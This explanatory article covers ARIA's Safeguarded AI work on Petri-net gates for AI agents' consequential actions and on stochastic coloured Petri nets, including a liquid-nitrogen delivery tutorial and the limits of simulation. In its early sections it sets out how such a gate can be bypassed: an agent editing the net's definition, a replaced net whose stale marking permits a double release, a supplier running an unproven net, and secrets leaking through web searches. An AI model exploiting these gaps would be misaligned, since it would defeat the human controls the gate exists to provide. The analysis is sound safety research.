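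Someone has to choose that chance of failure, and the people who bear the risk may disagree with the people who operate the system. Ammann wants affected groups to deliberate over which risks are acceptable, and is interested in bargaining methods for combining their preferences. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, Dalrymple (2024) also wanted such groups to decide whether each new system may go into use. A Petri net cannot settle these questions. Someone also has to draw the boundary of Basir's acceptable region, and when a language model drafts rules from a company's documents, people still have to look for what the documents omit.

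Who can change the net matters just as much. Gu and Zhu keep the net out of the language model's reach, but that separation is harder to maintain if the agent writes code. If the agent may edit the repository that holds the net's definition, changing that definition is a consequential action and must also go through the gate.

Authorised changes are also risky, because engineers have to repeat the proof and start the new net from a marking that matches the system's current state. Suppose an agent has already used the only slot in today's change window, and engineers then install a corrected net with its standard initial marking. The new net shows a free slot, so the agent can release twice. This can happen even if both nets have been proved safe, because the new net's marking violates initial correspondence.

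People outside the company need different evidence. Ammann notes that a regulator or customer must have good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question. A supplier could publish a valid proof for one net and run its agents with another.

### Can open-ended tasks be modelled?

Dalrymple set out to challenge the claim that nobody can formally define real-world safety. Dalrymple planned to build tools that would let experts in fields such as power grids and epidemics write models and specifications without being mathematicians. For the first applications, scientists should already broadly understand the process and be able to measure it, and small differences at the start should not make it unpredictable. These criteria are sensible for a demonstration, but success under them would not show that safety can be formally defined for tasks that don't meet them.

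Gu and Zhu's approach does not require a list of everything that an agent might read, write or try. The objection seems especially strong for language-model agents because nobody could write such a list in advance for a coding agent, but reasoning, retrieval and drafting are internal steps that leave the marking unchanged. The release agent's net has 32 reachable markings whether the patch changes one line or ten thousand.

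If the designer leaves an action out of the net, the agent cannot take it, because the gate refuses any proposal that matches no transition. This makes the agent less useful but not less safe. It is dangerous, however, to omit an outside event or a forbidden marking, because the gate then admits actions that it should refuse.

The reply therefore works well when the consequential actions are few and easy to recognise, such as payments, deployments and deletions, but less well when an ordinary step can also have consequences. In retrieval, for example, reading a local document may be harmless, but a web search sends its terms to an outside server, and those terms may contain a secret. If the designer counts a data leak as unsafe, web searches have to go through the gate too, and token counts alone cannot distinguish a harmless search from a leak. Almost every action taken through a command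 line raises the same problem.

A net can therefore protect a few important actions of an open-ended agent without describing the rest of its task. How useful this is depends on how much of the possible harm requires those actions. For example, most of the harm a release agent can do requires a deployment, but an agent that negotiates with customers by email can do much of its harm through the wording of permitted messages, which a net does little to prevent.

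### Richer nets for physical processes

Physical processes are also difficult to model because temperatures and fluid levels change continuously, and delays and breakdowns are partly random. ARIA's programme is investing in stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets (SDCPNs), which can represent all of these. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's total budget as £59 million.

An SDCPN extends an ordinary net in four ways:

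- Tokens carry data, as in other coloured nets.
- Each enabled transition waits for a random delay, which may depend on that data.
- The data can change continuously while a token stays in a place.
- Random noise can affect this change.

If x is a value on a token, such as a temperature, its change over a short time dt is

dx = f(x, p)·dt + σ(x, p)·dB

Here p stands for fixed constants such as flow rates, f gives the trend, dB is a random fluctuation and σ determines its size.

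Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed these nets in the early 2000s at the National Aerospace Laboratory in the Netherlands. They wanted to calculate the probability of a mid-air collision, which is too rare to measure by testing. *Bisimulation Relations Between Automata, Stochastic Differential Equations and Petri Nets* (2010) translates an SDCPN of a simple air-traffic situation into a general stochastic hybrid system with equivalent behaviour. The translation connects the nets to the existing mathematics of such systems, which also combine continuous change with sudden random events.

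Engineers can draw and run SDCPNs in Petrinaut, which *Safeguarded AI* (Vilkinsons, 2026) describes as a browser-based editor and simulator. The software company HASH developed Petrinaut and applies Safeguarded AI methods to chemical and pharmaceutical supply chains. *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (HASH, 2025) describes HASH's joint project with the University of Oxford to model such supply chains.

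A tutorial that ARIA published in September 2026 builds an SDCPN step by step for a company that delivers liquid nitrogen. The first version is an ordinary net. The customer's tank holds up to 54 units and starts with 42. When the level falls to 15, the company orders a delivery of 12 units, and at most two deliveries can be on order. They can therefore raise the level to at most

15 + 2 × 12 = 39

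A relief valve opens only if the tank is full, and in this net the tank never fills, so the valve never opens. A search through all reachable markings proves this for every order of events.

Such a search can also expose a bad policy. In a variant, the company orders more nitrogen after the customer has used 8 units, but some nitrogen boils off. If the customer uses 7 units while 35 boil off, the tank is empty and no order is on its way. The customer can't use the eighth unit that would trigger an order, so nothing more can happen in the net.

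The full SDCPN shows why the proof about the valve, though correct for the first net, might not hold for a real tank. Nitrogen that boils off raises the pressure, and the valve opens when the pressure reaches a set limit, even if the tank is not full. The first net has no place for pressure, so a real valve can open when the net has no enabled transition for it, which violates complete mediation.

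### Exhaustive checks and simulations

ARIA's tutorial describes checks that examine the complete graph of reachable markings. They determine whether the net can reach a given marking, how many tokens each place can hold, and whether any transition can never fire. These checks require a finite graph. Once tokens carry real numbers such as pressures, there are infinitely many states, and the tutorial calls formal guarantees for such models an open research problem.

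For these models, Petrinaut uses Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with random delays and disturbances and counts how often something goes wrong.

| Version of the nitrogen model | Question | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole units, no timing | Can the relief valve open? Can the system get stuck? | search of all reachable markings | proof |
| random delays, two customers | How often does a tank run dry? | simulation | estimate |
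| several gases and tankers | Which mix of tankers causes the fewest shortages? | simulation | estimate |
| continuous levels and pressure | How much nitrogen escapes through the valve? | simulation | estimate |

The ordinary net cannot be used to check whether a tank will run dry, because it allows the customer to use up all the nitrogen before the tanker moves. Adding delays makes this check possible. In the version with two customers, a tank with 16 units left lasts about 17 hours. If the only tanker has just left for the other customer, it needs about 9 hours to get there, 4 to return and 6 to reach the first customer. The trip takes about 19 hours in total, so the tank runs dry before the tanker arrives.

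Simulation gives weak evidence about rare failures. If 10,000 independent runs contain no failure, the failure probability may still be as high as 0.03%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure. Special methods need far fewer runs. Importance sampling, for example, makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects the result to account for this. According to the tutorial, the structure of SDCPNs suits such methods.

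More runs cannot correct a wrong assumption about the delays. The tutorial's simpler versions use exponential distributions for journey times, so with an average journey of 6 hours, about 2.7% of deliveries would arrive within ten minutes and 1.8% would take more than a day. The final version uses a more realistic distribution, but it still assumes that customers use nitrogen at a constant rate.

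The published example about vaccine shipments describes the more ambitious goal of determining whether an AI controller obeys its specification in all behaviour the model allows, including unlikely combinations of failures. Simulation samples only some of that behaviour. Manifund's *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI* reports on a team led by Jade Master that developed the Monte Carlo method now in Petrinaut. The team next plans to develop a temporal logic for SDCPNs and ways to limit state explosion by building large models from smaller ones. Master expects the theory to still need work when the programme ends in November 2027.
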